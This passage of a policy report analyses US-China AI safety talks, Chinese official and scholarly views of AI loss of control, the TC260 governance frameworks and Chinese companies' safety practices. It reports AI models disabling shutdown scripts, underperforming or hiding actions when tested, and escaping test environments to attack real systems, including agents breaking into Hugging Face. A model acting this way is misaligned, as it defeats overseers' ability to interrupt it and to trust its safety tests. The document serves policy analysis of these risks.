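The accusation of bad faith is weaker. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Global Times that runaway AI is a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming edge. But Amodei proposes to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee before asking anything of Chinese laboratories, which a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to do. In the same article, Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down. OpenAI has since slowed down, though because of accidents and not as part of an agreement.

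One way to judge the charge of containment is to ask whether China could get the export controls lifted by handling AI safely. If not, the controls would simply keep China behind rather than serve as leverage for safety. McGuire's plan fails this test because he would leave export controls out of the talks. Goldstein and Salib's plan passes because they would trade relief from the controls for a mutual slowdown. Amodei's plan falls in between, since he wants agreements with China but also wants the largest possible lead in the meantime.

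Beijing's reading describes American policy more fairly than it describes Amodei's position. In November the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, while Trump continued to resist limits on American companies. China therefore faces more of the pressure Amodei asked for, without the American slowdown that was supposed to accompany it.

Chinese institutions do not object to delay in itself. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put safety before speed in an interview with a People's Daily commentator. The official newspaper China Daily reprinted the interview in February under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). But the government is also pushing AI into every industry to drive growth, so it might well refuse a general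 slowdown even if the United States dropped its chip controls.

### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

The most specific Chinese proposal since the September summit came from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR. Choi (최) describes it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, drawing on a South China Morning Post report of 30 September. Liu wants the two countries to begin with common terms for AI risks that governments, companies and researchers could all use. The countries would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. He wants the arrangement to be modest enough to survive even if the technological competition worsens.

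The vocabulary would have to settle three questions:

- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous?
- What behaviour by a model counts as a security incident?
- At what point should rising risk lead a developer to slow or stop training?

Paul Triolo said a hotline needs a threshold before either government can use it, and an answer to the second question would supply one. The third question is more surprising. Liu, a scholar at a think tank close to Chinese state security, raised the subject of Amodei's essay two weeks after the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. His question implies that somebody should slow down at some level of danger, though he did not say that China should. It also leaves room for China to help decide what that level is.

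Much of the groundwork already exists. According to a June 2026 Tsinghua University report, Tsinghua and Brookings have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the point was partly to understand "why we define things differently". Liu adds a link between the definitions and what governments and companies would do.

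He prefers graded responses to fixed red lines because the technology changes too fast for anyone to define in advance what is unsafe. For example, an agent that probed an outside network might require a warning to the other government, and one that copied itself onto foreign servers might require its developer to suspend the model. This is more flexible than a single prohibition but easier to evade. A government that wants to keep training can claim that the danger still calls for only the milder response, and without verification the other side could not prove otherwise.

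Liu also says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed and outsiders worry about what they cannot see. That complaint is reasonable, but publishing a model's weights does not reveal how the company tested it or what went wrong during training. In August Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 got out of a British government testing environment, and CNA reports that Moonshot did not respond to questions about it. In a fair exchange, companies in both countries would start reporting such incidents at the same time.

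### Other scholars, other requests

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing has not publicly stated a clear agenda for the talks and has therefore let the United States shape much of it. She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, and she wants a joint technical working group on testing and incident reports, along with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also wants researchers to be able to meet without fearing trouble travelling afterwards, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

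Her colleague Sun Chenghao focuses more on military AI and on involving other countries. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle on nuclear weapons, taking it to the UN, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so China and the United States need to agree on red lines for its use in those systems. He insists that such cooperation would not create a "G2", a world run by two powers.

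Sun's interest in red lines puts him at odds with Liu, at least on nuclear weapons. Li Yan, from Liu's institution, also sees red lines as one way for a multilateral framework to contain the competition. She wants the two sides to compete by innovating rather than by cutting off each other's supplies, a request the Tsinghua scholars make less bluntly.

The scholars also disagree about how much the UN matters. Xiao's article never mentions it. According to AI Safety in China, a CICIR essay in May argued that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards an effective framework. That position is hard to tell apart from the G2 that Sun rejects. None of these writers speaks for the government, and some are writing partly for Americans, but their disagreements suggest that Beijing has left much of its position open.

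### Conditions and opening bids

A demand is a condition if China would walk away rather than drop it, and an opening bid if China would trade it away or quietly abandon it. Official statements rarely make clear which is which, so China's past behavior when it did not get what it asked for is better evidence.

| Demand | Cost to the United States | What has happened | Probable status |
|---|---|---|---|
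| Equal standing in wording and procedure | Very little | Washington has mostly granted it in 2026 | Condition |
| A voice and practical help for developing countries | Little | China agreed to two-country talks without it | Opening bid |
| Disclosure by American companies first | Moderate, in secrecy and embarrassment | A scholar has proposed it | Opening bid |
| No new restrictions just before talks | Moderate, in delayed controls | Xi met Trump three days after new chip rules, but no record has appeared of the AI session planned for November | Unclear |
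| Looser chip controls | High, in lost lead | China held the September talks without discussing them | Not a condition for talks, possibly one for limits on capability |
| The UN as the main channel | Conflicts with rules made by two countries | China set up a bilateral dialogue | Standing position, not a condition |

Equal standing is the hardest of these to test, because Washington has not recently refused it. The evidence that it is a condition is Cai's flat statement and officials' regular use of the formula. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated it on 13 November to a visiting American delegation, when he also called for more dialogue on AI and opposed treating everything as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Beijing has also kept its own name for the dialogue. Meeting this demand requires giving up so little that an American negotiator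 has no good reason to find out whether China would leave talks over it.

China has become more flexible about where it raises its complaints about chip export controls. Its delegates brought them into the Geneva talks, but UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制* reported that, according to US trade representative Jamieson Greer, they did not come up in the AI discussion in September 2026. Sun had told AFP in May that separate meetings on chips "may help create a better atmosphere", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. This was a small concession, because the same officials were also negotiating over trade and could raise chips there.

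Beijing's public statements about chips have been mild. When a reporter asked in December 2025 whether China would buy AMD's processors, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said only that he hoped the United States would keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded", according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, TechRadar reported. He has an interest in playing down Chinese demand, but his remark fits Beijing's efforts to steer companies towards domestic chips.

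All this evidence concerns talks and warnings. Washington has never offered China a mutual limit on frontier AI, so nobody knows whether Beijing would demand chips in return for one. Goldstein and Salib may be right that it would refuse to be left in second place, and that would be consistent with everything Chinese officials have said about fairness. But Chinese negotiators have previously accepted less than they wanted. In September, UDN reported, citing the Financial Times, that Beijing wanted the trade truce to last until the end of Trump's term, but the present one runs out in January 2027.

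The Chinese government has softened its demand for UN leadership more than its other terms. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue marked a change in China's position, Guo said the UN remained the "main channel" but also called the talks with Washington "an important pathway" (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In May, a commentary in Beijing Review (2026) had already recommended using both multilateral forums and bilateral talks.

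The conflict would arise if the two countries tried to make rules for everyone else. China invited Brazil and Indonesia into WAICO on the promise of a fair say, so it could not easily support a two-country council that told them which AI models they may train. Trump rejects global rules and could not easily accept the UN as the judge of American companies. Sun's treatment of the Lima principle offers a way round this for narrower agreements. The two governments would first bind only themselves and then invite others to adopt the same rule, at the UN if China wished, without giving the UN any authority over the original agreement.

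## How seriously Chinese leaders take the danger

The more danger Chinese leaders see in the AI race, the less pressure or incentive they need to accept a deal. But a government can demand a say in the rules for AI without being very afraid of the technology. Nobody outside the leadership knows how likely Xi and his colleagues think a catastrophe is, so outsiders have to infer it from official documents, one unusually direct speech by Xi, and the rules that Chinese companies must obey.

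### Who decides and who advises

Xi and the other members of the Communist Party's Politburo set the direction of China's AI policy. They study new technologies in closed sessions, and outsiders see only summaries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that at a session in January 2026, Xi warned about loss of control while discussing future technologies in general. Her comments appear in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of short commentaries published by Stanford University's DigiChina.

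The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces many of the rules on AI. It deals with the risk of AI escaping human control, and it also polices online speech. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the industry ministry are more concerned with spreading AI through the economy. The Ministry of State Security watches for foreign threats, and its minister considers American models that can break into networks to be one of them.

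Even together, these offices are not an AI safety agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) argues that neither government has institutions that combine the technical ability to test models with authority over national security and industrial policy. Until they do, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September fits that description.

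Several scientists who advise the government openly worry about superhuman AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. Both co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in the journal Science that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". Zeng Yi, who told China Daily that slow was better than sorry, went further at the UN Security Council in 2023. MIRI quotes him as saying that AI will pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

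All three are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Some of China's top AI thinkers started the association themselves, as the title of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* indicates. In that paper, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) also warn that the association faces substantial challenges at home. Geopolitechs is more sceptical. Its *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that academic debate has a limited effect on policy and that a committee close to the CAC could displace CnAISDA.

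That committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), may be the experts' most reliable channel to the government. It sets standards under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes, universities and companies helping to draft them. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that groups inside China had raised these issues and gained some traction with the leadership. The specialist said the government had put AI safety up for discussion but had not "made up their mind on what they think of it".

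### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the changes between versions are the best record of official language on loss of control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which carried out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, treated loss of control as a remote possibility. According to Outlook India's summary of a Reuters report, the framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humans for control.

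In version 2.0, a year later, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and only then acquire resources and seek power. They also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models. They took the document to reflect the views of technical experts and policy advisers, not necessarily those of the Politburo.

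TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, ten days before the Washington summit. By then engineers had seen some of the behaviour that the first version had described as hypothetical. In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same. They ask whether the speed and direction of the technology could exceed what humans can foresee and control, and call for vigilance. Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as his first reason for pacing, but the drafters don't conclude that anyone should slow down.

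The list of risks is more specific. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed section describes three kinds of case from industry reports:

- Models that received an order to shut down kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better result.
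- Models that wanted higher scores broke out of their isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems.

The last of these closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The drafters warn, as a researcher at an American laboratory might, that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt an AI system and makes safety tests less reliable.

The statement of principles is harder to interpret. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*), as it did in 2024. In the same sentence, it makes preventing safety risks the starting point and goal of governance, and says that development and security have equal weight. An official can therefore quote it to argue for a faster launch or a longer test. It ends with a call for active study of shared rules on catastrophic AI risks. This falls far short of adopting such rules, but a Chinese diplomat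 could cite the phrase if Washington proposed some.

TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk. It says certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software, tools and services. It lists this among the "inherent" risks of AI, the same broad category as models that deceive their evaluators. An American negotiator who accepted the Chinese classification as an agenda would be agreeing that US chip policy makes AI less safe. Beijing kept chips out of the AI session in September, but its delegates could use the classification to bring them back.

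### What legal force version 3.0 has

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained on the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, not law, but that regulators can use it to assess the companies they supervise. A company that ignored it would therefore be taking a risk even though it broke no rule. Parts of the text may become binding later, as standards bodies turn them into national standards and then into rules for particular industries.

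The government still has few ways to check compliance. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Officials rarely volunteer such a weakness while publicising their own document, so the admission is a good sign of sincerity. The lack of testing also means that a Chinese company can follow the framework on paper without anyone checking whether its safeguards work.

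### "Forestall loss of control"

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi 2026) is the official English text. The first of his four points was about development. In the second, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

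Xi followed his sentence about human control with one aimed at Washington, saying countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. MIRI quotes the passage on human control in its memo but stops before this sentence. Its account of Framework 3.0 likewise mentions the self-improvement warning and the deceptive models but leaves out the priority on innovation and the complaint about export controls. The quotations are real, but a reader who saw only MIRI's favourable selection would not learn that Xi and TC260 accompanied their warnings with objections to American policy.

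Specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about what Xi meant. Arcesati considers this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. She points out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal had suggested a still broader meaning, in which humans keep their own judgement and power in an age of thinking machines. Arcesati finds only one hint of concern about how models themselves work, in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks".

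The two terms are headings from TC260's framework, which weakens that hint. Wen says that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent risks and risks in use, and that version 2.0 added secondary risks, such as effects on employment and ethics. In version 3.0, the inherent risks include invented facts, biased data, faulty chips and foreign export controls. Xi may have had deceptive models in mind when he used the term, or his speechwriters may have borrowed the standard headings.

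The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, doesn't settle the matter either. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. In general use, it can mean that a machine fails to work according to its rules or its users' wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A faulty factory robot is out of control in the first sense, but an engineer can still switch it off. People who fear superintelligence are using the term in the second sense.

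Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, pays more attention to where Xi placed AI safety. Chinese leaders used to mention it at the end of a speech or in a list with other matters. In July Xi gave it a prominent place, days after discussing it at some length at a national science conference. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and connects it to the progress of Chinese models. In her account, while those models trailed the frontier, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. As the models near the frontier, the danger seems closer, and Beijing also needs to engage with foreign concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

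Chinese diplomats used this language before their country's models were close to the leading ones. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a runaway wild horse and wanted humans to be able to press a stop button, according to MIRI. The shift Lu describes is therefore in the speaker's rank, since China's top leader was now using words that an ambassador and a standards committee had used for years. His speech matters more than another UN statement would have because Chinese officials and companies look to it for guidance.

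If Lu is right about the cause and McGuire's plan widens the American lead, Chinese leaders with weak models might go back to thinking of loss of control as somebody else's problem. The fear McGuire hopes for would be fear of the United States, which could lead them to want limits on American AI without making them more careful with their own.

Framework 3.0 adds less support for the speech than its date suggests. Its passage on preventing loss of control repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and its preface refers to the four questions with which he opened. Xi had already adopted the committee's terms, and the framework then repeated his phrases. The two texts show that the system now has an agreed vocabulary, but they are not independent evidence of what its leaders believe. The boxed cases are better evidence, because Xi's speech contained nothing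 like them and someone had to decide to include them in an official document.

### Rules, drafts and money

China has done more to regulate AI than its critics often acknowledge. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls its rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. Regulators make companies register and test many models, and this has not dramatically slowed innovation. The early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the government's control of information online. Officials have since used the same tools for other purposes, such as the labelling of AI-generated content.

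What the rules leave out still reflects their origins. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. That exemption makes sense if the danger is what citizens might read, but much less sense if it is a model that escapes during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

More recent measures come closer to that danger. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They should also tell users about decisions an agent makes by itself and leave the final decision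 to the user. The economic planner's participation is significant because its job is to promote growth. But the reported terms include no limit on how capable an agent may become.

China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first in the world. The standard would be China's clearest move so far from advice to binding rules. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get round their test environments and attack real systems.

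Progress on a general AI law has been much slower. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it planned to submit a draft to the legislature, and several scholars published model laws. Later plans dropped that commitment and mentioned AI legislation only in general terms. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one expert draft, argued in official newspapers that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. She said China should also update existing laws, for example by adding assisted driving to the Road Traffic Safety Law. China has since added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new binding duties in it. In September Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry said that China was speeding up its research on AI legislation, according to The Straits Times.

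Zhang's defence is reasonable, since a country can regulate AI well without a unified AI law. But during the delay she was explaining, nobody had imposed new duties on the developers of the most capable models. A government that expected a catastrophe within a few years would probably have found a faster way to impose them, as Beijing did with chatbots in 2023.

The state pays for some research on extreme risks. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wrote *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) as part of a major project of the National Social Science Fund. He warns of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI and recommends safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and backup systems that tolerate errors. The project covers law and national security in general, so the grant shows only that such ideas are acceptable enough to receive public funding. The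 share of the state's AI research budget spent on keeping advanced models under control would be far more informative than any single project.

One ranking by a major state-affiliated think tank suggests that the share is unlikely to be large. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says the think tank's report accepted that advanced AI could escape human control, but made this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That summary appeared in the months before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, so opinion there may have changed. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) presents safety as a condition of growth, to be embedded in the "flywheel" of development. On this view, safety work makes AI better and more widely used, so safety is no reason to hold AI back.

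Beijing's actions fit this view better than they fit real alarm. The government has imposed duties on developers, some of them expensive, and is preparing more. It has not limited how powerful a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. Everything it has done so far falls under parallel rules, one of the four levels of cooperation.

### Three motives for the same words

Chinese leaders could say that AI must stay under human control because they fear accidents, want political control or want diplomatic standing. They may well have all three motives, but the strongest one matters because each would lead them to accept different agreements.

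Leaders who fear accidents should want limits that work, even unpopular or secret ones. The boxed cases in Framework 3.0, Wang Lihong's warning and the duty to interrupt agents are all consistent with such a fear. These leaders would have a reason of their own to share test methods and, if they became frightened enough, to slow down.

Political control has a longer history in Chinese AI policy. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a Korean commentary, notes that version 3.0 also covers illegal information that threatens ideological security, and "cognitive warfare", the manipulation of what a population believes. One appendix makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI. The article concludes that China fears technology escaping the order of state and society, whereas Americans fear it escaping humans.

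The fear of losing political control overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI, because an AI that obeys nobody does not obey the Party either. A government obsessed with control might therefore take a runaway model more seriously than a liberal government would. But the two fears lead to different tests. A model can refuse every forbidden political question and still help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, and a regulator who cares mostly about political content will pass it.

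The third motive is to look like a responsible power. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that, a day after his complaint about fearmongering, Guo Jiakun said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and cited Framework 3.0 as proof of China's efforts. China Daily quoted an expert who called version 2.0 part of a "China solution" to global AI governance. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* think Beijing would use engagement on safety as a performance and a chance to complain about export controls.

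But a government interested only in its reputation would probably sign more declarations. In September neither China nor the United States joined a statement on AI safety by more than 20 countries and regions, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* (2026). Beijing may have stayed out because others had written the text, which would be consistent with its complaints about Amodei's plan, but signing would have been an easy way to look responsible. Domestic rules for agents are also a poor way to impress foreigners, because few of them will read the rules.

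Speeches are weak evidence of which motive is the main one, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the three motives start out equally likely, and Xi would warn about loss of control with a probability of 90 per cent if he mainly feared accidents, 80 per cent if he mainly wanted political control and 90 per cent if he mainly wanted standing. A warning would raise the chance that fear of accidents is the main motive only from 33 per cent to 35. Suppose the CAC then quietly blocked a popular model because it had resisted shutdown in a test. If the probability of that is 50 per cent for leaders who mainly fear accidents and 10 per cent for the others, the chance that fear of accidents is the main motive rises to 73 per cent.

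The table lists some evidence that would distinguish the motives in this way.

| Evidence to look for | Main motive it would suggest | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for models that a company uses only internally | Fear of accidents | The 2023 measures exempt them |
| Regular tests for deception, escape and help with weapons | Fear of accidents | A CAC official says regular testing of guardrails is missing |
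| A popular model held back over a technical danger, without publicity | Fear of accidents | The chatbot delays of 2023 concerned general rules, not a dangerous model |
| Tests and penalties mostly for forbidden content | Political control | Early rules focused on online information |
| Strong words abroad and few new duties at home | Diplomatic standing | Duties on the makers of agents are growing, which counts against it |

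American officials could learn something about Beijing's intentions from whom it sends to the AI talks. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst says that sending technical experts, rather than diplomats without such expertise, would show that the talks were real. That would count against the view that China only wants to be seen talking. But it would not show whether China is motivated by fear of accidents or a desire for political control, because experts at the Cyberspace Administration of China work on both.

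The mandatory standard for agents should reveal more about leaders' motives. The appendix on agents in Framework 3.0 calls for giving each agent a unique identity and as few permissions as possible, having humans approve risky operations, and revoking an agent's credentials when it is retired. Unique identities help engineers trace accidents, but they also help the police trace users. If the final standard is strict about identities but vague about stopping an agent that resists, political control will look like the stronger motive. If it requires developers to prove to an outside tester that they can shut an agent down, fear of accidents will look like the stronger one.

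## What Chinese AI companies gain and lose from safety

Chinese regulators do not yet regularly test safeguards, so the companies that build the country's most capable models largely decide for themselves how carefully to handle them. The leading developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and ByteDance. All need more chips, the start-ups also need money, and most of the six give their models away to attract users abroad.

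### Chips, money and imitation

When the journalists Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026, nearly every researcher complained about a lack of compute, according to Lawfare. Safety tests need the same chips as training. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so a testing programme that took 5 per cent of the Chinese laboratory's compute would take 1.4 per cent of the American one's. The shortage therefore discourages thorough testing, but it matters less for precautions that need little compute, such as leaving hacking material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, considers leaving out such material a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de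 IA* (2026).

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs about $200 million. In 2024, Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) and lost nearly 3 billion yuan, according to its Hong Kong listing prospectus. Those figures are old, but a company in that position has little money to spare for research that doesn't improve its product. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for safety work with money from their other businesses.

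The need for money can also make a company more careful. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that as models become more expensive to train, companies will be more tempted to keep them closed and charge for access. A company can monitor a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

Following American developers has mixed effects too. A follower can copy safety methods that others paid to develop and learn from their accidents. But it has less reason to search for new dangers, because an American model will probably reveal them first, and it can't easily accept delays. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad. Its staff expect the usual six months between major models to stretch to a year or more if the company loses that compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.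 A company whose next model is already late will be reluctant to add another month of testing.

### Why companies give models away

Graham Webster explains in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open release attracts attention, which helps start-ups find investors and talented staff. It also saves chips. A company with too few chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, but people who download the weights use their own hardware. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the larger strategy to Huawei's in telecoms. The Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the products around them and profit from customers' dependence. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues observe in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it is uncertain whether this will be profitable.

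Competition for users is the companies' strongest incentive against safety work that hurts their business, because withholding a model means giving up the users it would have attracted.

Openness also has some safety benefits. The Standard (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Banning open release would take such tools away from defenders as well as attackers.

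### Promises and thresholds

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry group. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their systems can do, and study the safety of frontier AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers in these commitments, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The similarity is encouraging, but the commitments were voluntary and set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

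Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, a developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict a model's use if the model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. In the first tests, no model crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The framework is a serious attempt to define when developers should stop, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, unlike Moonshot and Z.ai, doesn't depend on selling models, so it had less to lose by writing it.

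DeepSeek does have something to lose. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) describe three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each risk.

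| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against the company's red lines, stricter safeguards and approval by a committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

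DeepSeek also says that before it publishes a model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its website. This is sensible, because those filters don't come with the downloaded weights.

One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 55, which puts it in L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it is no safer. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that its release would add little danger when a stronger model is already available. But then the least careful company can loosen the conditions for everyone else.

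DeepSeek also gives up little under the strictest tier while its models trail American ones. If it caught up, the policy might require it to withhold its best model when that model was most valuable. A committee of at least seven members from the company's own management, security, legal, product and other teams would make that decision, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

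The reported conditions also concern release, but OpenAI's agents escaped before release. Anthropic, by contrast, has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on safeguards, according to Liu. No leading Chinese developer appears to have announced a similar delay.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

Several companies have nevertheless held back capabilities or model weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The month before, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

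Z.ai made a smaller sacrifice in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and Ding and Anderson report that the company published the model's scores on two hacking tests, warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while trusted security partners examined the model. Two weeks may be enough to repair some known flaws, but anyone who downloads the model can use it for years to look for new ones.

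ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to an October headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. MiniMax does not appear to have published thresholds like DeepSeek's.

Removing dangerous material may also achieve less than it seems. Colville writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot stripped out dangerous cyber data and still produced a model only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark. One explanation is that a model good at writing and repairing software will also be fairly good at finding flaws in it, so removing the instructions for an attack may have left most of that skill in place.

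Concern about misuse probably explains some of these decisions. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' abilities in cybersecurity, and soon in biology, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Regulation and profit are also likely motives. The government had just proposed restrictions on exporting models, and Alibaba can make more money from a model that customers must pay it to use. For the United States, the motive matters less than whether the precautions would continue if selling access became less profitable or the regulators lost interest.

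### Outside tests, and who runs them

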